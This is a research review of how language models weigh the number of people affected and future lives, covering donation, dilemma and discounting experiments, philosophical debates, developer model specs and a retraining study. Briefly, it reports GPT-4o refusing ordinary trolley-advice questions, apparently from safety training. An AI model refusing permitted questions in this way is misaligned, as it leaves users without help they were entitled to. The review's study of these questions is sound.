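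| Version of GPT-4.1 | Open questions: future-focused | Charity choices: future-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The model moved towards the views of characters from elite universities. But when universities were random, so that prestige favoured neither side, the charity choices also rose by 53 points, while the open answers barely changed. Training on stories had a large effect on one measure of concern for the future and almost none on the other, so GPT-4.1's original 16.3% is weak evidence of a settled view about future people.

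The percentages also don't show how many future lives the model would treat as equal to one present life, or why it chose a charity. One of the present-focused characters argues that helping hypothetical populations means piling uncertainty on uncertainty. A model could prefer the present-focused charity for that reason while giving future lives full weight.

### Ranking concern for future generations

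A questionnaire can make respondents rank moral principles against each other. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). Each column holds a fixed number of statements, so respondents can't put everything near the top. Six statements concern duties to future generations.

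Zheng and colleagues published where people placed individual statements, but not where models placed them. They grouped the human rankings into three typical outlooks, which they call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability.

| Statement, shortened | Empathic protection | Civic decency | Liberty and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel some concern for future generations | +1 | −2 | +2 |
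| Consider the harms of powerful technologies | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Don't secretly shift costs onto others or the future | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Don't pollute for short-term profit | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Take responsibility for the planet's long-term health | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| Don't dump toxic waste carelessly | −1 | +4 | −1 |

In the civic decency outlook, general concern for future generations ranks fairly low, but careless waste disposal has the highest priority. Either statement alone could give the wrong idea of how much this group cares about the future. A low position doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, because the fixed columns force 56 statements below zero. In empathic protection, the most common outlook, protecting civil liberties is even in the lowest column.

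Models' placements might have been difficult to interpret anyway. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated only 0.10 with the original at temperature 0, and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. A statement about future generations could therefore move far up or down the ranking even if its content stayed the same.

### Future lives and Parfit's populations

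There seem to be no direct tests of how models weigh present lives against future ones. The survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney would be easy to adapt. A model would choose between saving 100 people today and saving a larger number in 25 or 100 years, with the prompt stating that both programmes are certain to work. Varying the larger number would show how many future lives the model treats as equal to 100 present ones, and varying the delay would show how that number changes.

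*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has a related design, in which models score the effects of voting for or against policies on subjects such as healthcare, prison sentences and eating meat. In one version, they score each five-year period separately, up to 30 years ahead. This can show whether later effects change a model's vote, but most people alive today will still be alive in 30 years. Models also don't have to choose between a number of present lives and a number of future ones.

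There also seems to be no published study that asks models to judge Parfit's best-known population cases. One of them leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one population has 1,000 people with very good lives, each with a welfare of 100, and another has a million people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Total welfare is 100,000 in the small population and 1,000,000 in the large one, so anyone who judges populations by total welfare has to prefer the large one.

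*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) formulates the repugnant conclusion in general terms: for any population, however large and however good its lives, some larger population with barely good lives is better. Philosophers disagree about whether a sound theory must avoid this result.

Judging by average welfare avoids the problem in the simple case, because an average of 100 is higher than an average of 1. But the paper shows that a similar problem arises when other people also exist. Suppose a million other people have a welfare of 0. Adding the 1,000 very good lives raises the overall average to about 0.1, while adding the million barely good lives raises it to 0.5. Someone who judges by the average would then also prefer the larger group.

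An experiment with models would have to specify who else exists. Otherwise, two models applying the same principle could give opposite answers because they assumed different background populations. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues, in which people favoured both higher totals and higher averages, would be a natural starting point because they provide human results for comparison.

### What a principle predicts about choices

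A high score for impartial beneficence doesn't predict scope sensitivity, because treating people equally is compatible with different views about how much the number of people should matter. A model that agrees that all human beings matter equally might recommend 100 times more money for a village with 100 times more people, or it might follow Taurek and give every person the same chance of rescue.

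A model that endorses equal concern violates that principle if it gives less to a child because she lives far away, or values lives differently based only on nationality. To find such conflicts, researchers need to test the same version of a model on both the principle and the choices.

Even a model's stated principles may depend on how the question is worded. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes a benchmark of 4,350 questions about animals. Models gave more harmful answers when asked whether it was "okay" to experiment on an animal than when asked whether it was "problematic".

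Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tried to infer models' views from trade-offs between answers. The five questions included whether it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 sets of answers that satisfied a constraint, so agreeing more with one statement could require changing its answer to another. A model with stable preferences should make consistent choices across rounds.

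Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than random choice at the 5% significance level. The models' choices also suggested more support for some controversial policies, such as using personal data without consent for the benefit of society, than the models expressed when they answered freely. Seror notes that the survey doesn't test whether these views carry over into action or advice.

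Other researchers have started to test models' stated concern for animals under more realistic conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces ANIMA, a set of 26 questions for grading a model's reasoning about animal welfare in unfamiliar situations. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), another benchmark, MANTA, tests whether a model keeps its position under three rounds of pressure.

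*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. Nine models each drove two simulated tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or take a detour, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200. The tractors never ran out. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they were able to use the controls.

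When the instructions said that morality would be part of the score, without defining it, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8% of them. Five of the six reasoning models in the main comparison stayed below 6%. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six drove over more than 84% of the animals.

A questionnaire about animal welfare resembles the first set of instructions, because its questions also make clear that morality matters. It may therefore predict behaviour poorly when a user asks only for a larger harvest. Even with the moral instruction, adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect.

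Models also protected different animals in their choices than in their written answers. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models readily continued sentences about killing pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. In the harvest game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are the farmer's property. Each decision involved only one animal, so the game doesn't show whether a model would give up more to avoid killing ten than one.

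## Where the methods disagree and why

Depending on the experiment, language models give slightly less to larger groups, value each extra life less than the one before (on a logarithmic curve), or save the larger group almost every time. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What varied | Typical result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | 1 to 3 million children | Gifts fall slightly | $5 buys the same help in any crisis |
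| Ratings of wins and losses | £0.20 to £12 | Nearly flat alone, nearly proportional in a list | Not moral verdicts |
| Paired choices | Lives, years of health | Logarithmic rise | The curve may reflect reliability, not value |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | Mostly 1 to 5 people | Most models save the larger group if no one has to push | Few numbers, and a rule against killing interferes |
| Delayed rewards | Days to decades | Recent models usually wait | Money, not lives |
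| Questionnaires | Whose welfare counts | Many models endorse equal concern | Few questions include numbers |

Some of the disagreement could come from the models rather than the methods. None of the 16 models in Raiyan's donation experiments is on the main list that Mazeika and colleagues used for paired choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as models become more capable, so the choice of models probably isn't the whole explanation. But two models could rank hundreds of outcomes similarly and still respond differently to a hundredfold rise in the number of people affected.

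### One case or several

The best evidence that format matters comes from experiments that kept the model the same. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano gave ratings that changed fairly little with the amount of money when they saw each sum on its own, but were nearly proportional to the amount when they saw the same sums in a list.

A donation prompt usually mentions one group, while paired choices and dilemmas show two, which makes the number of people affected easier to judge. This could explain why verdicts rise with that number in some methods but not in others.

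Format explains less about how steeply the verdicts rise. Paired choices also show both numbers, yet the fitted curves are logarithmic rather than proportional.

Comparison can also draw attention to something other than the number. When Raiyan's models divided money between one described girl and a fund for millions, the girl's advantage grew. Those options differed in vividness as well as size, whereas the sums in the list differed only in amount. Seeing cases together may make their clearest difference matter more. To test this, a researcher could list Raiyan's six group sizes in one prompt, describe every group the same way, and ask the model to divide a large budget among them.

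### What reasoning changes

Written reasoning seems to shift verdicts in different directions in different studies. In Raiyan's experiments, telling models to think step by step raised the identifiable victim effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Mazeika has said, without publishing figures, that reasoning brings the exchange rates between lives much closer to 1. In Samway and colleagues' car dilemmas, models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first.

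These results may be compatible because they measure different things. Raiyan compared a vividly described child with an abstract group in separate prompts. An exchange rate near 1 means a model treats people from two countries alike, but the same model could still give 10,000 people barely more weight than 100. Only the car dilemmas test whether a larger number of lives counts for more, and their numbers go no higher than five.

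One possible explanation for all three results is that reasoning develops whatever considerations the prompt supplies. A prompt about one hungry girl supplies details of her life, while a prompt with two groups suggests the principle that every life counts equally. If this is right, reasoning should shrink the girl's advantage when she and the larger group appear in the same prompt, a combination that Raiyan did not test.

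The word "reasoning" also covers different interventions. Raiyan found that instructing models to reason strengthened the preference for a single victim, while some models trained to reason preferred the larger group. Those models differ from the others in many ways besides their reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) used more closely matched models, comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family on 30 tests of general cognitive biases. The reasoning model was no less biased in any of the four families. Most of the models' errors were also in the opposite direction to people's, so a test designed to detect human biases could miss them.

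In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, copies of the same model became more willing to endorse harm for a greater good after discussing a dilemma together. Groups of people show a similar shift, but the factors that predict it in people did not explain it in models.

### A claim about reasoning, retested

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers to the lever and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Himmelreich repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026).

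The original prompt named the trolley problem but didn't describe the two groups, so the models had to recall their sizes. It contained the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no, along with the number of people who would die. Himmelreich also tried three variations and collected 100 answers from each model to each version. The table shows how often the models answered yes. The two models whose names start with "o3" are reasoning models.

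| Dilemma and model | Original | Order of "yes" and "no" swapped | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lever: o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
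| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The lever result depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o looked much less utilitarian than the reasoning models on the original prompt, but 69% of its answers were refusals or unclear. When the prompt described the scenario or asked what was permissible, at least 94% of the answers from each of the four models were yes.

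Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training, which can lead models to refuse requests for advice, but this is probably not the full explanation. The prompt that described the scenario apparently still asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. The refusals may have occurred only when a prompt both asked for advice and lacked detail.

GPT-4o-mini's high scores on the lever dilemma are weak evidence of a moral view, because the model also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

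The footbridge result held only in part. When the prompt described the scenario, only the reasoning models ever chose to push, but on the original prompt they usually refused to answer. Asking whether pushing is permissible is also a different question, since someone can think it is allowed without thinking that anyone should do it.

Answers also changed with the date. On the original lever prompt, GPT-4o said yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model. The critic who reran the exchange-rate experiments also got inconsistent answers from GPT-4o-mini. Given the same choice between $30 and a human life, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. When Mazeika tried the prompt, the model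 chose the life more than 95% of the time.

### Choices that change with the labels

Takemoto's 2023 version of the Moral Machine labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that its code did not balance the outcomes between the two labels. When the groups differed in size, Case 1 saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to strongly prefer saving the larger group, with an effect of 0.5.

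Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and gave four open models 16 versions of each. The versions combined eight wordings or layouts with two sets of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Some versions changed the punctuation or the order of the options, but none changed the facts. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The figure was 1.3% for Llama 3 8B and zero for Llama 2 7B.

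Agreement across all 16 versions of a question is a strict standard. A model with an independent 13% chance of changing its answer on each new version would score about the same as Llama 3.1 70B. The temperature was 0.6, so some answers would have changed even without rewording. Oh and Demberg also tried questions with an obvious answer, where one outcome killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B averaged at least 94% correct with either set of labels, but it was right on all 16 versions of a question only 64.5% of the time. Its worst results came from an unusual layout that listed "(B)" before "(A)".

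The preference for saving more people was fairly stable in this model. When the groups differed only in size, a rewording changed its choice in 22% of cases on average, compared with 59% for age and 70% for gender. Without the layout that reversed the labels, the figure for size drops to about 14%. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", which their evidence supports for age and gender but much less clearly for group size. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be more stable.

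Mazeika and colleagues also changed the labels, for instance to "Red" and "Blue", and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. Both results can be right, because Oh and Demberg counted changes in single answers, whereas each utility averages over many answers and can stay stable even when many of them change.

### Prices that don't fit one scale

Averaging doesn't remove every inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models' judgments about flights, flats and hotel rooms could come from a single scale of value. Each prompt described a user's tastes. In some cases, the model estimated the most this user would pay for one item. In others, the prompt gave two items with their prices, and the model estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

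A model's estimates of what the user would pay for each option should agree with its direct comparisons between options. Suppose it estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $350, and up to $300 for one that costs $280. The first flight is worth $50 more than its price and the second $20 more, so when the model compares them directly, it should answer that the second has to become $30 cheaper to be equally good value.

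Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the set of item values that best fitted the average answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed the test for all nine combinations of user and type of item, while Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four.

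The clearest mismatch was between judging one item and comparing two. Depending on the model, the two methods' estimates differed by more than chance could easily explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured different items in 2% to 13%. The listed prices may have contributed, because only the two-item questions included them, and a price indicates what such an item normally costs.

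Ford and colleagues studied prices rather than moral verdicts, and they used only one wording for each kind of question. They also didn't test people, whose stated prices are inconsistent too. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that a donation experiment and a set of paired choices measure the same underlying value. Mazeika has accepted that models don't have a single utility function.

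### A wrong curve, two curves or noise

Suppose three models rate the importance of crises that affect 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model rates the crises one at a time, repeats this a week later, and then rates them together in a list.

| Model | One at a time | One at a time, a week later | In a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 |
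| B | 20, 22, 24 | 20, 22, 24 | 1, 40, 100 |
| C | 31, 12, 25 | 14, 33, 20 | 22, 35, 11 |

Model A's answers consistently follow one regular curve, although someone who thinks importance should rise in proportion to the number of people would call it the wrong shape. Model B's answers follow a different regular curve in each format, and collecting more of them would not show which curve represents its values. Model C's ratings are mostly noise. Its two sets of single ratings average 22.5 for every crisis, so a researcher who saw only the averages might think that the number of people consistently had no effect on its ratings.

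GPT-4o's logarithmic utilities are the best evidence for a regular curve like Model A's. They stayed similar across seven languages, and their correlation across temperature settings was above 0.99. But the curve's shape can change even when the correlation is high.

The evidence is stronger for curves that depend on format, like Model B's. It includes the ratings of money and the price experiment, where differences between formats remained after averaging.

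Noise like Model C's is clearest in the small, older models that chose by label in the car dilemmas. GPT-4o's change over nine days is harder to classify, because its answers were stable within each day. Raiyan's donation curve probably combines a weak trend with a lot of variation. All the prompts behind it described one group at a time, so it is unknown whether the trend would hold in a different format.

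### Varying numbers and time together

No published study seems to have tested how language models respond when both the number of lives and the delay vary. Mazeika and colleagues studied numbers and delays in separate experiments, and the delays applied only to money. The British survey of government policies varied both, but its respondents were people.

Testing the number of people and the time horizon together matters because a weak response to numbers can exaggerate a preference for the present, just as it can a preference between countries. Suppose a model would spend up to $10 million to save 100 people this year, but only $5 million to save 100 people in 50 years. The number of people the later programme would have to save to be worth $10 million depends on b, the exponent in the power function.

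| Exponent b | Lives in 50 years equal to 100 today | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 200 | 1.4% a year |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2.8% a year |
| 0.2 | 3,200 | 7.2% a year |

The delay halves the spending in every row, so the differences between the discount rates come only from b. A researcher who asked only how many future lives equal 100 present ones could not tell whether a high answer came from discounting the future or from responding weakly to numbers.

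A minimal study could combine four numbers of people saved (100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000) with four delays (none, 10, 50 and 200 years) to make 16 programmes. The model would decide whether a government should fund each programme at various costs, all payable today. The highest cost it accepts would measure how much it values that programme. The prompt should state that the programme is certain to work, that the people would otherwise die, and that each would gain the same number of healthy years.

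The results would show whether the number of people and the delay affect spending independently. If they do, a 50-year delay that halves the spending on 100 people should also halve the spending on 100,000. But the delay might reduce the larger sum by less, because people discount large amounts of money less steeply than small ones. In that case, no single discount rate would describe the model.

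A study should present each programme both alone and in a list, with reasoning turned on and off, and on at least two dates, to separate a regular curve from format effects and noise. With eight costs, four wordings, both orders of the answer options and ten repeats, one round of single-programme questions would require 10,240 answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 179,000 for their main scale.

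Another set of prompts could test deadlines separately by keeping the delay at 50 years and moving the date by which the government judges its results from 20 to 100 years away.

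## What the shifts imply for specifying a model's values

If a model's moral verdicts strengthen more slowly than the number of people affected grows, that is a mistake only if every extra person should count in full, and moral philosophers disagree about that. The disagreement matters for value specification, which means stating, or teaching by examples, which values a model should act on. A developer who wants to correct the model's verdicts has to decide how much they should change as the number of people grows.

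### Whether numbers should count

The usual case for proportional weight starts with what each victim loses. Someone who drowns in a flood loses just as much whether nine other people drown or 9,999 do. If all of these losses are equally bad, 10,000 deaths are a thousand times as bad as ten.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, agrees that each victim's loss is the same however many others there are, but he denies that the losses add up. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek argues that if the five die, none of them loses more than David would have lost. He would flip a coin to give each person a 50% chance, even if there were fifty people on one side.

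Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks that another owner may do for David whatever David may do for himself, and therefore has no duty to save the five.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that people may favour their own lives because those lives are their own, and that this permission doesn't extend to a bystander. He also rejects Taurek's conclusion that, if someone may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, a bystander with nothing to lose may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die.

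Parfit points out that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, which Taurek does not dispute. Fifty equally bad headaches spread across fifty people involve about as much suffering in total, even though no one feels all of it. Parfit concludes that saving the larger group treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Taurek and Parfit disagree about whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for any single person. A flat curve is defensible if Taurek is right, while Parfit gives each person equal weight, which points to a proportional curve. Neither view supports a logarithmic curve, on which the thousandth victim matters less than the first.

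Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, discusses a middle position in which numbers matter but a rescuer need not always save the larger group. A lottery weighted by group size would be one example. In Taurek's case, it would give the five a five-in-six chance of getting the drug. Someone who used this lottery for paired choices would pick 100 people over 10 at odds of ten to one, and 1,000 over 100 at the same odds, so utilities fitted to those choices would rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of people. GPT-4o's logarithmic fit is therefore compatible with weighting everyone equally in such a lottery, though there is no evidence that the model was doing this.

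### One grave harm or many small ones

Many people think that five deaths are worse than one but that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Philosophers call this view limited aggregation. The table compares it with the other two views.

| Choice | Proportional weight | Taurek | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent one death or five deaths | Five deaths | Either | Five deaths |
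| Prevent one death or a million headaches | Depends on how bad a headache is | Compare the death with a single headache | One death |
| Prevent one death or any number of headaches | The headaches, if there are enough | Compare the death with a single headache | One death |

Parfit suspects that some people who hold this view are really giving priority to whoever would be worst off. He tests the idea with a case in which many people spent yesterday in agony, while one person, Z, had only minor pain. Today someone can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. Anyone left unhelped, whether Z or one of the others, will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. Priority for the worst off therefore gives no reason to favour Z, so anyone who still wants to help Z needs another explanation.

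That explanation is hard to find if only outcomes matter. A thousand of the minor pains in one life would be worse than the day of agony, so it would be strange if no number of them, spread across different lives, could be worse. Parfit offers an answer for people who don't judge acts by outcomes alone. A person facing a grave harm may have a more urgent claim to help, even if the many small harms together are the worse outcome.

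Limited aggregation also has trouble with harms of intermediate size. Suppose ten people each losing both legs outweigh one death, ten people each losing one leg outweigh one person losing both, and so on through smaller injuries down to a headache. If that takes ten steps, 10 billion headaches outweigh one death. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to name a step at which no number of the smaller harms outweighs the larger one, or deny that "outweighs" is transitive.

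If limited aggregation is right, a developer cannot use a single curve to specify how a model responds to the number of people affected. Under that view, the number should matter a lot when everyone faces the same harm, but not at all when the choice is between preventing headaches and preventing a death. Experiments that vary only the number of deaths would not test the second case.

### Whether a later life counts for less

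The mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The wound is as bad for that child as it would have been for a child the next day. At a constant discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would outweigh 39 billion deaths in 500 years.

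Most arguments for discounting are about something that often accompanies delay. Economists commonly write the discount rate for money as

r = δ + ηg

where δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in people's incomes, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used 0.1% for δ, 1.3% for g and 1 for η, which gives 1.4% a year. It justified the 0.1% by the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefits.

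The ηg part is a good reason to discount money, because an extra pound does less for someone rich, but not to discount lives, since a life isn't obviously worth less when the person has a higher income. If we discount lives only at the remaining 0.1% a year, 100 lives saved a century from now count for about 90 saved today. The median respondent in the survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney would have counted them for about two.

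A stronger argument for discounting lives is that giving future lives full weight could demand too much of people now. If investment keeps producing returns and there are many generations to come, almost any sacrifice today could do more good later. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen replied in 1992 that this is a reason to limit how much any generation must give up, which doesn't require treating a later death as less bad.

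A developer could address each of these reasons separately in a specification. The model would estimate how many people a programme is likely to save, allowing for the chance that it fails, and how much each would benefit. It would not reduce the value of those benefits further because they come later. If it still recommended far less for later lives, the cause would have to be one of its estimates, which a user could check.

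### Tiny chances and vast populations

Proportional weight also has problems. Suppose one programme will certainly save 1,000 people, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion people over the whole future. The second saves 10,000 people on average, so a model that multiplies lives by probabilities would choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Anyone could then control the model's verdict by putting a large enough number in the prompt.

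If a developer tells the model to ignore chances below some level, such as one in a million, the model will ignore small risks that add up over many answers. For example, if each of a billion answers has a separate one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

Logarithmic weight makes the gamble on 10 trillion people unattractive, because going from a thousand people to 10 trillion raises the logarithm only about fourfold. But the chooser also turns down gambles that are plainly worth taking, such as a 50% chance of saving 9,000 people instead of saving 100 for certain.

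Proportional weight can also lead to Parfit's repugnant conclusion that a large enough population with barely good lives is better than a smaller one with very good lives. That conclusion is about which people should exist, whereas a rescue usually concerns people who exist whatever the rescuer decides. Someone can count every person in a flood equally and still deny that adding people with barely good lives improves the world. This distinction is harder to maintain over long periods, because a dam that serves a valley for two hundred years will influence who is born there. An evaluator then has to ask how much it matters that more people come to exist.

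### The same rescues in different bundles

One objection to logarithmic weight applies however these disputes are settled. If saving N people in one decision is worth ln N, the value of a set of rescues depends on how someone groups them into decisions. Ten decisions that each save 10 people are worth 10 × ln 10 in total, or about 23.0. A single decision that saves 100 people is worth ln 100, or about 4.6, which is exactly a fifth as much.

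The table shows more ways to save 100 people. The plain formula gives no value to saving one person because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the last column uses ln(1 + N) instead.

| Decisions | People saved in each | Total value with ln N | Total value with ln(1 + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 69.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 34.7 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

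The differences are large enough to produce absurd trades. A single decision would have to save 10 billion people, more than the world's population, to be worth as much as ten decisions that save 10 people each.

Only a proportional curve avoids the problem. If grouping makes no difference, saving N people at once must be worth the same as saving them one at a time, or N times the value of saving one. Splitting a rescue into parts raises the total value if the curve bends downwards from zero, and combining rescues raises it if the curve bends upwards.

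The argument assumes that the values of separate decisions can be added, which Taurek would reject. Someone could also apply the logarithm to the total number of people saved so far, but a person's claim to help would then depend on how many people the rescuer had already saved. An agent that had already saved 10 people would value saving another 10 at about 0.69, but after saving 1,000 it would value the same rescue at about 0.01. A model that works in many separate conversations would also need to know which total to use, such as the total for the current conversation or for every copy running that day.

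For many questions, none of this matters. If a model makes a single choice between saving 10 people and saving 100, all else being equal, saving 100 has the higher value on any rising curve. Fitted utilities used only to predict such choices don't have to be added up.

The way cases are grouped can affect how an agent divides a budget among them. Suppose an agent at the relief fund ranks applications by value per dollar, and food costs $10 per person. A district with 100 hungry people could submit one application for $1,000, worth 4.6, or ten applications for $100 each, worth 23.0 in total. Splitting the application would make the district's value per dollar five times as high without feeding any more people. An agent that chooses its own batch sizes, or divides a job among copies of itself, could create the same distortion even if no one is trying to exploit it.

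Discounting can cause a similar inconsistency. With a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.2 a year, saving 100 people in 30 years is worth as much as saving about 14 today, and saving 150 people in 35 years is worth as much as saving about 19. An agent would therefore plan to save the 150. Thirty years later, saving the 150 would still be five years away and worth only as much as saving 75 immediately, so the agent would save the 100 instead. A constant yearly rate, including zero, never causes this reversal.

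### What human approval can teach

Developers often train models on people's approval by asking a rater which of two answers to the same prompt is better. If the prompt is about a famine that affects three million people, both answers address a famine of that size. The rater's choice may show which answer is clearer or kinder, but it doesn't directly show how the recommendation should differ for a famine that affects 300.

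The model can learn how the number of people affected should change its answer only by combining ratings of different prompts, but raters judge each prompt alone. Suppose they approve when it recommends donating $500 to help 300 people and, separately, when it recommends donating $500 to help three million. Training on these ratings would teach the model to recommend the same donation however many people are affected, even if every rater would reject that pattern after seeing the two recommendations together.

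Raters could instead see two prompts that differ only in the number of people, with the model's answer to each, and say whether the answers differ by the right amount. These ratings would give the model direct evidence about how its answers should change with scale. But some raters might ask for a difference mainly to look consistent, as in surveys that show people several amounts.

Approval training probably isn't the only source of weak responses to numbers. A base model without it gave ratings of money that barely changed with the amount, and in the car dilemmas by Samway and colleagues, preference training made models save the larger group more often. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models' values become similar because the models learn from much of the same text. If that text also reflects people's weak response to numbers, better ratings in approval training would have to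 correct a tendency the models had already learned.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

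A model could follow these descriptions and still show almost any of the curves discussed so far. The number of people harmed is often a foreseeable consequence, but foreseeing it doesn't determine how much worse harm to 1,000 people is than harm to ten.

The firm boundaries mostly depend on the kind of harm. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out helping with "critical and high severity harms" such as genocide, terrorism and the creation of biological weapons. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) compared it with the later version and found these red lines unchanged. They guard against some of the largest disasters but give no guidance on ordinary choices, such as how to divide a health budget between two towns.

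The 2025 version also told models to default to inaction when two of its most fundamental rules conflicted. The instruction is the same whether inaction leads to five deaths or five million.

The 2025 version called for extra care with actions whose effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mowshowitz reports that the new version moves the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so users can now override it. He regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. The new version also has a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even when the situation looks like a test.

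The passages Mowshowitz quotes mention the future mainly in connection with who should decide. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. This is a reason for a model not to impose its own plan for the next century, but it doesn't settle how much weight the model should give to people born in that century when a user asks which of two dams to build.

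OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. OpenAI thus leaves much of the weighing to the people who instruct a model. But a user who asks for help dividing a relief budget may have no view about how to do that weighing, and that may be why they are asking the model.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Good character alone doesn't settle how scale should affect a moral verdict. Taurek and Parfit both start from equal concern for all six people, but Taurek would flip a coin to decide between saving one and saving five, while Parfit would save the five.

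Worked examples could help with either kind of document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several principles support, so they teach little about hard cases. A more informative example would have a model divide money between a village of 10 people and one of 1,000, with the cost per person stated.

### Retraining a model on a simulated assembly

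Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's values by training it to match a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. For the simulation, the researchers drew citizen profiles from US census data and had language models answer as those citizens would. For each pair of outcomes, this gave the share of simulated citizens who preferred each one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until its answers followed similar proportions.

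After the training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority in 90.6% of test comparisons, up from 73.2%. Its policy preferences also became less politically biased on the researchers' map, which placed models alongside simulated politicians. On open questions, the model named the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so the utilities still predicted some of its answers.

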